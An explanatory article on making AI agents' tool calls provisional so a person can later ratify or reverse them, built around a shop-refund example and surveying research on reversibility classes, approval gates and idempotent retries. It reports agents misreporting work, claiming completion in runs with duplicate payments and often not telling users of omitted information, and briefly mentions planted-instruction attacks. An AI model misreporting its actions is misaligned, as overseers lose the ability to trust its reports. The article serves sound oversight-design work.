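# Provisional actions for AI agents: recording what an agent does so that a person can ratify or reverse it later

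## What it means for an agent's action to be provisional

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database, a payment service or an email account. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, a short, structured request that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a payment number and an amount to refund. The software around the model, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls the harness, checks the request, runs it with the agent's credentials and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request. Some calls only read data, while others have an effect, meaning a change outside the agent, such as a changed record, a payment or a sent message.

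Every effect an agent has passes through the harness, so a developer can add a log, a pause or a way to undo actions there. An action is provisional when the harness has recorded it but it is not yet final because a person still has to decide on it. The agent continues working until this later decision, called the adjudication, in which the person ratifies the action and so makes it final, reverses it, or upholds part of it.

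One older model for a provisional action is the database transaction, which *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defined as a group of actions that either all take effect or leave nothing behind. Another is the provisional ballot in United States election law, which a voter whose eligibility is in doubt casts on election day and officials later accept or reject.

Most of what agents do today seems reversible enough to be treated as provisional. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's developer interface. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's model, Claude, classified the calls one at a time, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where version control makes most edits easy to undo. The irreversible share is probably higher in a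 shop or a bank.

### A record, a refund and an email

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $180 lamp arrived broken. The shop's agent reads the complaint, looks up the order and changes its record from "delivered" to "returned, damaged". It also asks the payment company to refund $180 and emails the customer to apologise and confirm the refund. An hour later, the shop's manager opens the complaint and sees that the attached photograph shows a different lamp. The manager now needs to know how much of what the agent did can still be reversed.

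*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever undoes the change must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change.

The order record comes close to meeting all three, as long as the customer cannot see the order status online. The shop owns the database and can write the old value back. But if a warehouse clerk has since added a note to the record, restoring the whole saved copy deletes the note.

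In the refund case, another company holds the money. *Canceling a refund*, a help page from the large payment company Stripe, says the shop has "a very short window" to cancel, and a member of staff must cancel card refunds on Stripe's website. Stripe's page for programmers, *Cancel a refund*, says software can cancel a refund only while it is waiting for the customer to take some step, which happens only with certain payment methods. So the agent can start an ordinary card refund but has no way to stop it. Once the window has closed, the shop must charge the customer again. *Can a refund be canceled or voided?*, from Stripe's competitor Checkout.com, gives much the same advice and adds that the shop should tell the customer before taking the new payment. This new charge is a compensating action, one that cancels an earlier effect as far as it can. It may well fail, because the card may have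 expired or the customer may refuse.

The email is the hardest of the three to reverse. A Gmail user can retract a message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds after sending it, depending on a setting (Google, *Send or unsend Gmail messages*). After that, nobody can recall it, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. In 1981, Gray called an action "real" if nothing can undo it once done, and gave cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, says that payments and messages are difficult to reverse because the agent does not own what it has changed.

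One effect can also make another harder to reverse. Before the email went out, the shop could cancel the refund just by changing its books. Now that the customer has a written promise of $180, taking the money back also means breaking that promise.

### Three points at which a person can decide

The manager could have decided before the agent acted, while the effects were waiting, or (as happened) after they were out.

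With an ordinary approval prompt, a person decides before the agent acts. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), an interface for supervising agents that use a web browser, developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user before any action labeled "always", such as uploading a file, and runs those labeled "never", such as scrolling, without asking. For those labeled "maybe", such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask. No action labeled "always" happens without consent, but the agent has to stop each time. Anthropic notes that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. In its data, some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. People who face constant prompts also tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

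A person can instead decide while an effect is held. The agent does all its work, but the email stays a draft and the refund sits in a queue inside the shop. The manager can then see all the steps together, which matters because steps that look fine individually can be wrong in combination. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent investigating a computer outage. The agent reads log files that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the team on duty. Reading the logs is necessary and notifying the team is expected, so only someone who looks at the whole sequence can notice that the key may have ended up in the message.

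A reviewer who decides after an action has taken effect has the most to look at, because the result exists, but the least power over it. Chen and colleagues found this trade-off across the existing defences they surveyed. Early checks can block damage, while late ones have more evidence of what the agent actually did but may be unable to prevent anything. Shi and DiFranzo go further, writing that a checkpoint that comes after a payment, a message or a changed record "records consent too late". That is right for the email but too strong for the order record, because a manager who looks the next morning can usually still put the old value back.

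One task can mix these arrangements. A sensible shop might let the agent change the order record immediately but hold the refund and the email until the manager has seen the photograph.

### The states of a provisional action

A provisional action passes through a short series of states, shown here for the refund.

| State | What has happened | The $180 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The agent has written the tool call and nothing has run | The request sits in the record next to the complaint |
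| Held | The harness has prepared the effect but not released it | The refund waits in the shop's own queue |
| Carried out but reversible | The effect exists, and someone can still cancel or compensate for it | The payment company has the refund, and staff can still cancel it |
| Ratified | A person has made the action final | The customer keeps the $180 |
| Reversed | A person has rejected the action | The shop discards the queued refund, cancels it or charges the customer again |
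| Partly upheld | A person has accepted some of the action | The manager allows $60 and withholds or recovers $120 |
| Expired | Time ran out before anyone decided | Depends on whether the refund was held or already carried out |

An action is either held or carried out at once; it doesn't have to go through both states. Settlement is the moment when the effect becomes final or the system discards it.

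The database models behind this scheme don't let an action be partly upheld. Gray allowed a transaction only two outcomes, committed or aborted, after which only a compensating transaction could correct it. Chen and colleagues list five states for an agent's task (active, validating, committed, aborted, compensated), and none covers partial acceptance. A manager dealing with a complaint needs that option. Partly upholding a refund is easy while it is held, because the manager just edits the amount. Once the shop has paid out $180, allowing only $60 means getting $120 back from the customer.

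A system can also check an action again after a person approves it and before releasing it. In *Faramesh* (2026), a design for software that controls what agents may execute, a deferred action waits until a person approves or rejects it, a time limit passes, or new information about policy or circumstances arrives. If the person approves, the software evaluates the action again under current conditions before running it. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that does the same because the agent's permissions may have changed during the wait. In the shop, the customer might have obtained the money through the bank in the meantime, and acting on the old approval would then pay the customer twice.

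Expiry is the state most likely to cause trouble, because it has opposite results for held effects and those already carried out. *Right to History* treats a held action that times out as rejected, so nothing changes if nobody responds. An effect already carried out becomes permanent if nobody reverses it within the undo window, the time during which reversal is still possible. For example, an email with a 30-second undo window becomes final 30 seconds after the agent sends it, even though nobody ratified it.

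### GoEx and the case for judging afterwards

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to set out this idea for language-model agents. It addresses how a user can let an untrusted agent take sensitive actions and then verify that they matched what the user wanted. Users had usually checked beforehand, by reading the code or the proposed call. The paper argues that code is notoriously hard to understand and that checking the result is much easier in many cases. It uses the term "post-facto validation" for having a person judge the outcome after the agent acts.

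They give the example of a cake, which is better judged by tasting it than by reading its recipe. They grant that an audit report might be different, since checking the process may be preferable there. The refund falls somewhere between the two. Anyone can see that $180 went to a certain customer, but whether the customer should have received it depends on the photograph and on how the agent interpreted it.

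Acting first is tolerable only if mistakes do little lasting harm, so the software that Patil and colleagues built, also called GoEx, combines undo with limits on possible damage. For calls to web services, the software looks up the reverse of each action in a table. If the table has no entry, the language model writes a reverse call, and the system notes for next time whether it worked. The researchers admit that this guarantees nothing. They aim to let the model be wrong at most once, and developers who need a stronger guarantee can fill in the table themselves and confine the agent to the actions in it.

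GoEx offers two ways to make a database change provisional. Under "reversal", the change takes effect at once and the model writes an operation to undo it. Other users can keep working, but the undo operation may not work correctly. GoEx therefore tests the change and its undo operation on a miniature database first, though the model also writes the miniature, so the test can miss the model's own errors. Under "versioning", GoEx holds the change in an open transaction until the user commits it or rolls it back. The database guarantees that a rollback restores the old state, but it runs more slowly. Long before GoEx, database researchers had extended the reversal approach to chains of steps, called sagas.

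Some actions cannot be undone, as Patil and colleagues acknowledge, using email as an example. For these actions they propose "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance how much harm they can do. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from the bank account. An agent might have permission to read email but not to send it. GoEx does this crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only the credentials for that service. A request to send a Slack message therefore unlocks only Slack.

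Restricting an agent's credentials is less of a safeguard than it seems. In the running example from Patil and colleagues' paper, an assistant should email the user's boss but instead sends something sensitive to the wrong person. The assistant needs the same credentials to email either person, so withdrawing them would prevent both the mistake and the task. A better approach for email is to hold the message as a draft. Patil and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that services offer a preview of an agent's changes for the user to approve.

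The premise that outcomes are easy to judge is also open to doubt. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the visible checks but broke a requirement. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent, and they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect.

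A better display may not fix this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. Both studies are small, and neither compared judging afterwards with approving beforehand, so they do not show that approval prompts would have caught more errors. They do give reason to doubt that a person will recognise a bad result on sight. A refund is simpler to inspect than a program, but a busy manager could easily miss the wrong lamp in the photograph.

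Being able to undo an agent's actions may even make people check them less carefully. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which cites GoEx as an example of rollback, warns of this moral hazard. If reversal is readily available, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to watch their agents, while whoever runs the reversal service bears the cost. One remedy the paper proposes, borrowed from insurance, is to have users pay a premium or part of each loss in return for the right to a rollback.

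## Sorting actions by whether they can be undone

Before an agent starts work, its developer has to decide which actions may run immediately, which the harness should hold, and which need a person's approval first. One way is to classify each possible action by how well someone could recover from it. Waghmare and Sufi built a five-class scale around their three conditions for exact restoration: the old state is fully recorded, it can be written back, and no outsider has seen or used the change. The last column below applies their scale to the shop.

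| Class | How far someone can recover | Default policy | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Run | Looking up the order |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Run, then notify | Changing the order record after saving the old value |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a courier with a fixed cancellation fee |
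| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Refunding a card |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or make up for it | Never run without a person's authorisation | Emailing the customer |

The refund is R3 rather than R2 because only staff can cancel an ordinary card refund, and the cost of undoing it is neither limited nor predictable. The shop can charge the customer again, but that charge may fail.

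The email is R4 because it deliberately gives information to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi put every such disclosure in R4, even if the sender can later delete the stored message, because the recipient may already have read it.

The order record is harder to classify because many order systems email the customer automatically when a status changes. Under Waghmare and Sufi's current convention, a change that triggers a notification is classed by the change alone, so the record could be classed as R1 even though the customer has already read about the return. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance. A cautious shop would switch off the automatic email or treat the change as R4.

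Their policies only let an action run or make the agent ask. Holding the effect instead suits R3 and R4 actions that no later step depends on, such as the refund and the email. If the agent had to buy a damage report from an outside assessor before it could continue, holding the purchase would stop the task anyway, so the manager might as well approve the purchase in advance.

### When a correction counts as recovery

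Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes. They were interested in users who change their instructions while an agent is still working, and in how much of the finished work the agent can then adapt. Their "idempotent" actions change nothing, like reading a file. "Reversible" actions have an exact inverse, "compensable" ones can be followed by something that leaves an acceptable result, and "irreversible" ones have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. (The first name is confusing, because programmers normally call an action idempotent if repeating it makes no further difference. Deleting a file fits that description and is hardly harmless.)

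The two scales classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the agent can send a correction. That is reasonable if the email gave the wrong delivery date, but much less so if it promised $180 or contained a password. They also count a settled payment as irreversible, whereas on Waghmare and Sufi's scale it could be R2 or R3 if the shop had some way to get the money back. A developer who borrows either scale therefore has to decide what result the business would accept, which for messages depends on their content.

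Zhai and colleagues argue that the actions an agent has already taken limit its flexibility, however well it plans. The proof follows from their definitions: if an action has no exact inverse, following new instructions requires compensating for it, and if it has no remedy, the new instructions cannot be fully met. They define a task's "reversibility ratio" as the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with four tools, for looking up orders, changing records, refunding cards and sending email, would have a ratio of 2/4, or 0.5.

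They then infer that at least half the steps in such a task would have an unavoidable downside. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, but an agent might look up fifty orders for every email it sends. The ratio is more useful for comparing sets of tools than for predicting what will happen in a task.

The paper's experiments compared two ways of responding to changed instructions, starting again or going back only as far as the earliest step that conflicted with the new instructions. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3 and simulated tools, the results were about equally good, but starting again wasted 14.6 times as many steps. The paper recommends changing the tools by adding cancel functions or moving irreversible steps later in the task.

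### Why a tool's name is not enough

A tool that runs database queries can read one row or delete a whole table. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect, and lower it only for narrow kinds of request that a rule recognises. An unrecognised tool gets R4 unless it comes with trusted labels.

These rules have to identify something known to be safe. Checking that a query lacks the word "DELETE" isn't enough. Even a query that begins with SELECT, the standard command for reading data, may call a function that changes the data.

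The same request can belong to different classes in different companies. Waghmare and Sufi class a general tool for writing to a small database as R4, and a rollback can't help because the change is already final when the tool returns. But a shop that saves the old row first can lower its order updates to R1. It has to declare what it saves, how it would restore it and how long it keeps the copy. If the save fails, the original class applies again. The classifier checks only that the declaration exists and that the harness has confirmed the copy, so the shop must still make the backup and restore the row itself. A saved copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure. Some differences are less obvious, such as whether a browser restores an unsaved draft after someone closes the tab.

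An action's class also depends on who would undo it, because the class describes what a particular person or program can restore with the access it already has. A recent refund may therefore belong in a lower class for the manager than for the agent. A table that lists refunds as "cancellable" without specifying who can cancel them will mislead whoever sets the agent's permissions.

An agent's earlier steps can also change an action's class. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's software raises to R4 any tool that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. This rule would apply to the agent that read a secret key in a log file before messaging the team on duty.

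### How far to trust the labels

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for connecting agents to tools. They class 62.1% as R0, 5.8% as R1, 3.4% as R2, 7.3% as R3 and 21.5% as R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are R4. An AI system helped draft and audit the labels, all of which are still drafts. The percentages also count each tool once, regardless of how often agents use it.

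MCP lets a tool's maker label it as read-only, as destructive or as reaching the outside world, and a developer could use these labels instead of the registry. Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their classes for the 481 tools where they could find them. The resulting class differed from the registry's for 118 tools, or 24.5%. It was stricter for 85 of them and laxer for 33.

Part of the gap was inevitable, because no combination of the makers' labels translates to R2. But the choice between the makers' labels and the registry's also changed whether 61 tools would need approval. Of these, 41 needed approval under the makers' labels but not under the registry's. The reverse was true for the other 20, 14 of which the registry classes as R4. We can't tell from this comparison which labels are right, because it has no independently checked answers. The MCP specification warns against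 relying on the makers' labels unless their source is trusted, and a careless or malicious maker could easily label a destructive tool as read-only.

The registry did worse when Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools. Two lacked enough evidence to rate. Of the other 148, Sufi's rating matched the registry's for only 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools the registry listed as R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 listed in between. Of the 31 tools listed as R1, Sufi rated only one as R1. This is worrying for provisional actions, because R1 tools are the ones an agent can use to change things without asking.

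The figure of 75 out of 148 should not be read as an accuracy rate, because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, saw suggestions from an AI system and approved 139 of the ratings in batches. At least one suggestion was mistaken: the AI system proposed R0 for a browser search tool and missed an option that writes the results to a file. Many differences were about whether to count outside observers or who was supposed to do the recovering. Independent reviewers with clear instructions might agree much more often, but no one has tested this. Until someone does, a developer should treat the registry as a first draft and test every R1 entry against the system where the agent will work.

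### Rules, a model's judgement or a search for a way back

An advantage of declared rules is that they always put the same request in the same class, and a person can see why. Waghmare and Sufi's software passed all 738 checks of its rules. Because the expected answers came from those same rules, this shows that the software follows them but doesn't show whether they are right.

They also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, noting where their software would have paused for approval. Of these runs, 949 included an attack, such as instructions planted in the data the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action. Their software would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that pauses before every change would have paused before 18 of them.

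The entire difference came from treating web browsing as a possible leak, because a page request can carry private data in its address. When the researchers counted browsing as ordinary reading, their software also caught only 18. The finer scale didn't reduce interruptions either. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have paused 1,904 times using the finer scale, compared with 1,895 using the simple rule. So classes may help a developer choose which effects to hold, but a shop that wants fewer interruptions will probably need to group decisions.

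A language model can instead assess each action in context. For example, it can detect that an email promises money, which no rule about the email tool would reveal. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a model to allow or block actions that its approved lists and its sandbox (an isolated area for running programs) do not cover. Its developers ran the same test cases repeatedly to find unstable decisions. A split such as six approvals and four blocks usually meant the model's instructions were too vague, so the developers made them more precise until the decisions became more consistent.

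The agent's own judgement is a weaker safeguard than a separate model's. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a tool's output left out something relevant. In one version of the test, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the researchers described the action with a reversible verb. The agents also seldom told the user. In another version, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user in at most half of those runs. Even with an irreversible verb, one model often did not mention that a second record had matched the request until the cancellation had gone through. A wrong R1 label removes the approval step, and it may also make the agent less careful if the agent is more willing to act when it believes it can undo the result. The notice that should follow an R1 action ought to come from the harness, too.

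In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried searching for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed. When the agent proposes a change, the software works backwards through the proposed steps and looks for a step that would undo each one. It then scores every undo step from 0 to 1.

The score for an exact inverse is the confidence the person attached to the entry. For a compensating action, the software multiplies that confidence by the share of value left after any loss. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Sending something to the outside world scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one unrecoverable step makes the whole sequence score 0. POLAR refuses anything that scores below 0.80.

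The search does not run or simulate the undo steps, so a high score means only that they exist in theory. It also relies on labels written by people, and if those labels omit an irreversible effect, a bad action can get through. This reliance makes it an extension of declared rules, with the benefit that a reviewer can see the proposed undo steps.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average task score improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. But in retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The strongest model tested scored best with no safeguard in all three businesses.

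They also tried a separate model as a critic. It had a higher average score than POLAR in ten of the 18 combinations, although many of the differences were small. POLAR did better in all six airline comparisons. The critic was adapted from an earlier system, so this comparison of two particular programs doesn't establish which general approach is better.

The broken lamp example illustrates POLAR's trouble in retail. The actions it blocked most were returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers are often entitled to request. Whether an action can be undone does not determine whether it is correct. In its main tests, POLAR refused low-scoring actions outright, whereas a provisional system could hold them for the manager. Kang and colleagues built a version that asks for consent, but they could not verify its results.

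It is also unclear whether the search helped. One airline test allowed only exact inverses, and because the airline tools had none, the software refused nearly every change. Its gain was 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests, so blocking nearly all changes worked about as well as searching for ways to undo them. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm either version prevented.

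### What happens when confidence replaces labels

One shortcut is to let an agent take irreversible actions when the system is confident enough. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a system designed to make agents faster. The system guesses the next tool call from a user's past calls and can run the guess before the model has finished writing the real call. A wrong guess wastes only a little work if the call is read-only, but a payment may already have gone to the wrong person.

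They simulated streams of 400 calls, with 45% going to tools they had labelled unsafe to run early. The guess was always the user's previous call to the same tool, so it was wrong when the user wanted a different target. The figures below are averages over five streams.

| Rule for running a guess early | Wrong irreversible actions per stream |
|---|---|
| Run every guess | 124 |
| Run unsafe tools only above a confidence threshold of 0.7 | 40 |
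| Never run tools labelled unsafe before confirmation | 0 |

The zero follows from the design, because a system that never runs unsafe tools early cannot do so by mistake, however bad its guesses are. Song and colleagues say this themselves and treat the experiment as a way to measure how many correct calls the design delays, which was about 41 per stream. The result also depends on the labels being right. They were right by definition in the simulation, but the disagreements over the MCP registry suggest that nobody should assume this in practice.

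The confidence threshold failed because "confidence" meant how closely the new request resembled an old one. A request to pay one supplier can look almost identical to last week's request to pay another. Using data from a public test of tool use, Song and colleagues found wrong guesses with a similarity as high as 0.9995. A threshold of 0.9 still let through between 33% and 60% of the wrong guesses.

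In this test, "confirmation" means only that the guess matches the call the model would have made, not that a person has approved it. If the model's own call would refund the wrong lamp, the check succeeds and the refund goes ahead. Declared labels can stop the system from acting too early, but someone still has to decide whether the action was right.

### How often deployed agents do something irreversible

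Few measurements exist of how often agents take actions that can't be undone. The most direct is Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. The company also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement. It could not tell real actions from tests, so some of the financial trades in its data may have been simulated.

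The figure is low partly because Anthropic sampled individual calls, so a coding agent that edits files 200 times counts far more than a shop agent that sends one email. Irreversible calls can also add up over a long task. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of 50-call tasks would include at least one. This is only an illustration, since real calls are not independent. But the share of tasks with an irreversible call matters more to a developer than the share of calls.

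In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute examined 177,436 publicly available MCP tools. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of usage that went to tools that change something, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein estimated usage from downloads, which do not show how often agents called a tool, and many of these changes are as minor as editing a file. The growth came mostly from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer. These tools are also the hardest to classify in advance, because the same mouse click can open a menu or pay an invoice.

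For a shop, the simulated retail conversations in Waghmare and Sufi's replay may be a better guide than Anthropic's average. Their software would have paused at 776 of 3,591 calls (22%), or about 1.7 times per conversation. That count includes actions the shop could compensate for as well as irreversible ones, and it depends on how the researchers classified the retail tools.

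## Keeping a record that can be decided on later

When the shop's manager opens the complaint an hour after the agent acted, the manager's options depend on what the harness saved at the time. A log line such as "refund issued, $180" doesn't show why the agent thought the refund was due, whether staff can still cancel it, or that an email has already promised the customer the money.

Some actions need only a short record. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent whose file changes a user can undo with a single command. For each change, OpenDev logs the type of operation, the file's path, the time, an identifier and the file's previous content. That is enough because OpenDev can restore the old content by itself. A refund involves another company, a customer and a judgement about a photograph, so its record has to be longer. If the agent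 sends the refund immediately and the lamp was one item in a $400 order, the harness might write the following.

| Entry | The $180 refund | Why the manager needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message, received at 10:00 | Shows what the agent was responding to |
| Action and arguments | Refund $180 of this payment to the original card, sent at 10:02 | Shows exactly what the agent asked for |
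| Evidence | A copy of the photograph, the order line naming the lamp, the returns policy in force that day | Lets the manager judge whether the refund was due |
| Prior state | $400 paid, nothing refunded, no dispute with the bank | Shows what has changed since |
| Means of reversal | Staff cancel on Stripe's website; after that, tell the customer and charge $180 again | Shows what reversal would involve |
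| Undo window | Very short, with no published length | Shows how urgent the decision is |
| Dependent actions | The email promising $180; the order status "returned, damaged" | Shows what else to correct |
| Idempotency key | A random label, safe to reuse until 10:02 the next day | Lets the harness repeat the request without paying twice |
| Outcome | Carried out, with Stripe's refund number | Separates a finished refund from a failed or unknown one |

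The photograph matters most here. The harness should save a copy rather than a link, which may later lead to a different picture or to nothing. The agent's summary ("photo shows broken lamp") can't replace it, because the summary repeats the mistake that the manager needs to find.

According to *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), software can check whether such evidence includes all the required facts, where each fact came from, and whether the agent's assertions match the facts. The software cannot decide whether the conclusion is right, so it passes that question to a person. The design also stores which version of the policy applied and whether the actor had authority in that case. In one of the paper's examples, a junior underwriter has technical access to a function but no authority to use it for the case at hand.

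A record should include the conditions under which each action can be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a commit (a saved set of changes) in Git, the version control program. After an ordinary commit, the command restored everything they measured. After a commit made in the middle of a merge, it restored the files but lost Git's markers showing that a merge was under way. They recommend that a record list the affected state, who has authority to restore it, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which that action works. For the refund, one condition is that the customer's card still accepts a charge.

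Dependent actions are easy to leave out because they often happen in other systems. Shi and DiFranzo point out that reverting a file on one computer does not retract a software release, and that cancelling a tool call does not remove copied data. The harness can link the refund to the email because both belong to the same task, but it cannot detect that the customer has spent the $180 on another lamp.

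Shi and DiFranzo also want the record kept long enough for an affected person to discover the effect and respond, which may be well after the shop has ratified the action. But a customer's photograph and payment details are sensitive. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting a retention period for each class of action, limiting access by role, and preserving the relevant records once a dispute begins.

The harness should write most of these entries before it sends the request and add the outcome afterwards. If it wrote everything afterwards, a crash in between could leave a refund with no record. If it writes the entries first, a crash leaves only the outcome missing, and the manager at least knows where to look.

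### When nobody knows whether the refund went through

Suppose the harness sends a request for the $180 refund at 10:02 and the connection drops before Stripe replies. The request may never have arrived, it may still be on its way, or Stripe may have paid the refund and the reply got lost. The harness gets the same error in all three cases, so it can only write "unknown" under "outcome". The customer may not get a refund if the harness gives up, but sending the request again may pay out $360 in total, because Stripe would have no reason to refuse a second $180 refund on a $400 order.

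*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope when a service carries out an action but its reply never reaches them. It used 12 tasks in simulated business software, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Each trial paired two runs with the same random seed, one in which everything worked and one in which the reply was lost. The main study used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, in two agent frameworks, with three recovery methods. Running each combination on every task with 20 seeds gave 2,880 pairs.

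In runs without a fault, the agents completed the task 83.54% of the time. Among the pairs where they completed the fault-free run, they recovered from the lost reply in 46.72%, meaning they finished the task with every required effect and no duplicates.

| Recovery method | Recovered, if able to do the task | Trials with a duplicate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call, up to three times | 42.77% | 53.33% |
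| Repeat it with an idempotency key | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Repeat it with the help of a local journal | 43.89% | 51.67% |

The journal did hardly better than plain repetition. The software noted each change it sent, but the researchers gave it no undo actions and did not let it query the service. A record kept by the shop can prove that the harness sent a request, but the shop has to check with the service to learn whether anything happened next.

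An idempotency key avoids this problem by moving the check to the service. The harness sends a label with its request, and the service stores the label with the result. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result without acting again. This only works if the service checks the label, since otherwise it will act twice.

That is why keys helped so unevenly in UndoBench. Only three of the 12 tasks used a service that supported them, and on those tasks the agents always recovered and never caused a duplicate. For subscription renewals, recovery rose from 40% to 100%. Three other tasks had no duplicates because repeating the action overwrote the same data or broke a database rule. All the duplicates that occurred with keys came from the other six tasks. With so few distinct tasks, the overall gain of 10.72 percentage points could be due to chance.

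Sah and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The models completed 79.20% of runs that had no fault, but after a fault they recovered in only 21.48% of cases with plain retries and 33.20% with keys. When the researchers added key support to all 12 services, recovery rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates. In most of the remaining failures, the model had returned an empty or invalid response before calling any tool.

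When the researchers interrupted four tasks that each involved several changes, neither plain retries nor keys recovered any of the runs. Checking the state before retrying recovered 25.89% of them.

Repeating a request automatically is crude when a capable model could first check whether the refund went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, let agents check before retrying in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and told them to perform every action exactly once. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models caused duplicates in only 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first.

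The same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs when the original request was merely late, because the agent looked, found nothing and sent the request again before the first one arrived. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs, as there was no error to prompt a check.

Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Suppose an agent finishes its task within a time T whenever the original request has vanished, which means it must resend the request within T. Now suppose the original is only delayed, by more than T plus the time that changes take to become visible. The agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had vanished, so it resends, and the action happens twice.

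Waiting helps if the longest possible delay is known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, agents that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of runs right. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, agents that waited an hour got only 84% right. Offering keys on every service worked much better, cutting duplicates from 28% to 4% without any waiting. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or had changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness can prevent both errors if it, rather than the agent, creates one key per intended effect, stores it in the record and attaches it.

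Li also found that when a service offered no way to check, the strongest models usually asked a person for help, so they produced duplicates less often (13% of runs with a fault, against about 30% where they could check). Across all the models, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate. The "outcome" entry should therefore come from the service's reply, never from the agent's account of it.

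A random key stored in the record avoids two problems that computed keys can have. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, compute the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block would get a new key and lose its protection. Sah and colleagues compute theirs from the task, the tool and the arguments, so two identical refunds for two broken lamps in one order would count as one.

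Mansoor and colleagues also let their check return "unknown" instead of "true" or "false". Their software resends only after a "false". After an "unknown", it waits and checks again. This protects against a service that is slow to show its changes, though Li's late requests would still produce a definite but wrong "false".

Idempotency keys expire, which is a problem if a person may not decide for days. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells developers to retry with the same key and the same details for up to 24 hours, then stop and find out what happened. Stripe may delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and it treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new (*Idempotent requests*). Checkout.com's *Idempotency* also gives 24 hours as the default, while *Idempotent requests* from Chargebee, a billing company, gives 30 minutes. A proposed common standard, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP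 Header Field* by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, was still a draft in October 2026. A manager who finds on Monday that the outcome of Friday's refund is unknown must therefore check with the payment company before anyone retries it.

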